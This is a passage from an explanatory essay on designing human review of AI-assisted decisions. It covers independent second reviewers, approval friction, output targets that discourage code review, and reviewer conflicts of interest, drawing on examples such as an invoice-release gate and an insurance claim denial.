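If the second reviewer mostly trusts the first and catches only a tenth of what she missed, the two together catch 64% of errors. Either way, a team that adds a second review without reducing the number of cases or hiring anyone gives each reviewer half as long per case, which could make them miss more additional errors than the second review catches.

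At the invoice gate, an independent second reviewer would receive the user's request and report.csv, but not the first reviewer's decision. The software would release the file only if both approved. The word "separately" in the AI Act seems to describe this arrangement, but the Act doesn't explicitly say that the second reviewer mustn't see the first one's decision.

### Authority and incentives

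A reviewer who spots a problem must still be able to stop it. The legal tests all require some form of authority, but authority granted on paper is hard to use if every refusal means an argument. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a blog post about AI in universities, points out that a system steers people towards approval if approving takes one click and rejecting takes several steps or a written justification. The antibiotic prompt in the trial by Meeker and colleagues instead made the questionable choice take more effort.

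Targets can steer people in the same way. The company that He and colleagues studied measured its success in merged pull requests, so an engineer who spent an afternoon examining a colleague's code produced fewer of her own and delayed the colleague's. Managers watching this target would have seen the gain in output but not the decline in reviews with comments. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human approval. The second recommendation is probably safer, since reviewers can meet a target for comments by writing trivial ones.

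Reviewers should also answer to someone who doesn't gain from their approvals. The two doctors who denied van Terheyden's claim worked for Cigna, the company that would have to pay it. An outside reviewer found in his favour. One case proves little, and an outside firm can have reason to please the company that hires it. But an organisation can test its own arrangement by sending a random sample of approved cases to people with no stake in the result and counting how often they disagree.

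Keeping the reviewer independent is harder in a small team. If the finance reviewer rejects report.csv, the audit is delayed, and her manager may have promised the auditor the file by noon. Her employer could let her refusal stand unless someone outside that chain of command overrules it in writing and signs their own name to the decision to send the raw invoices.
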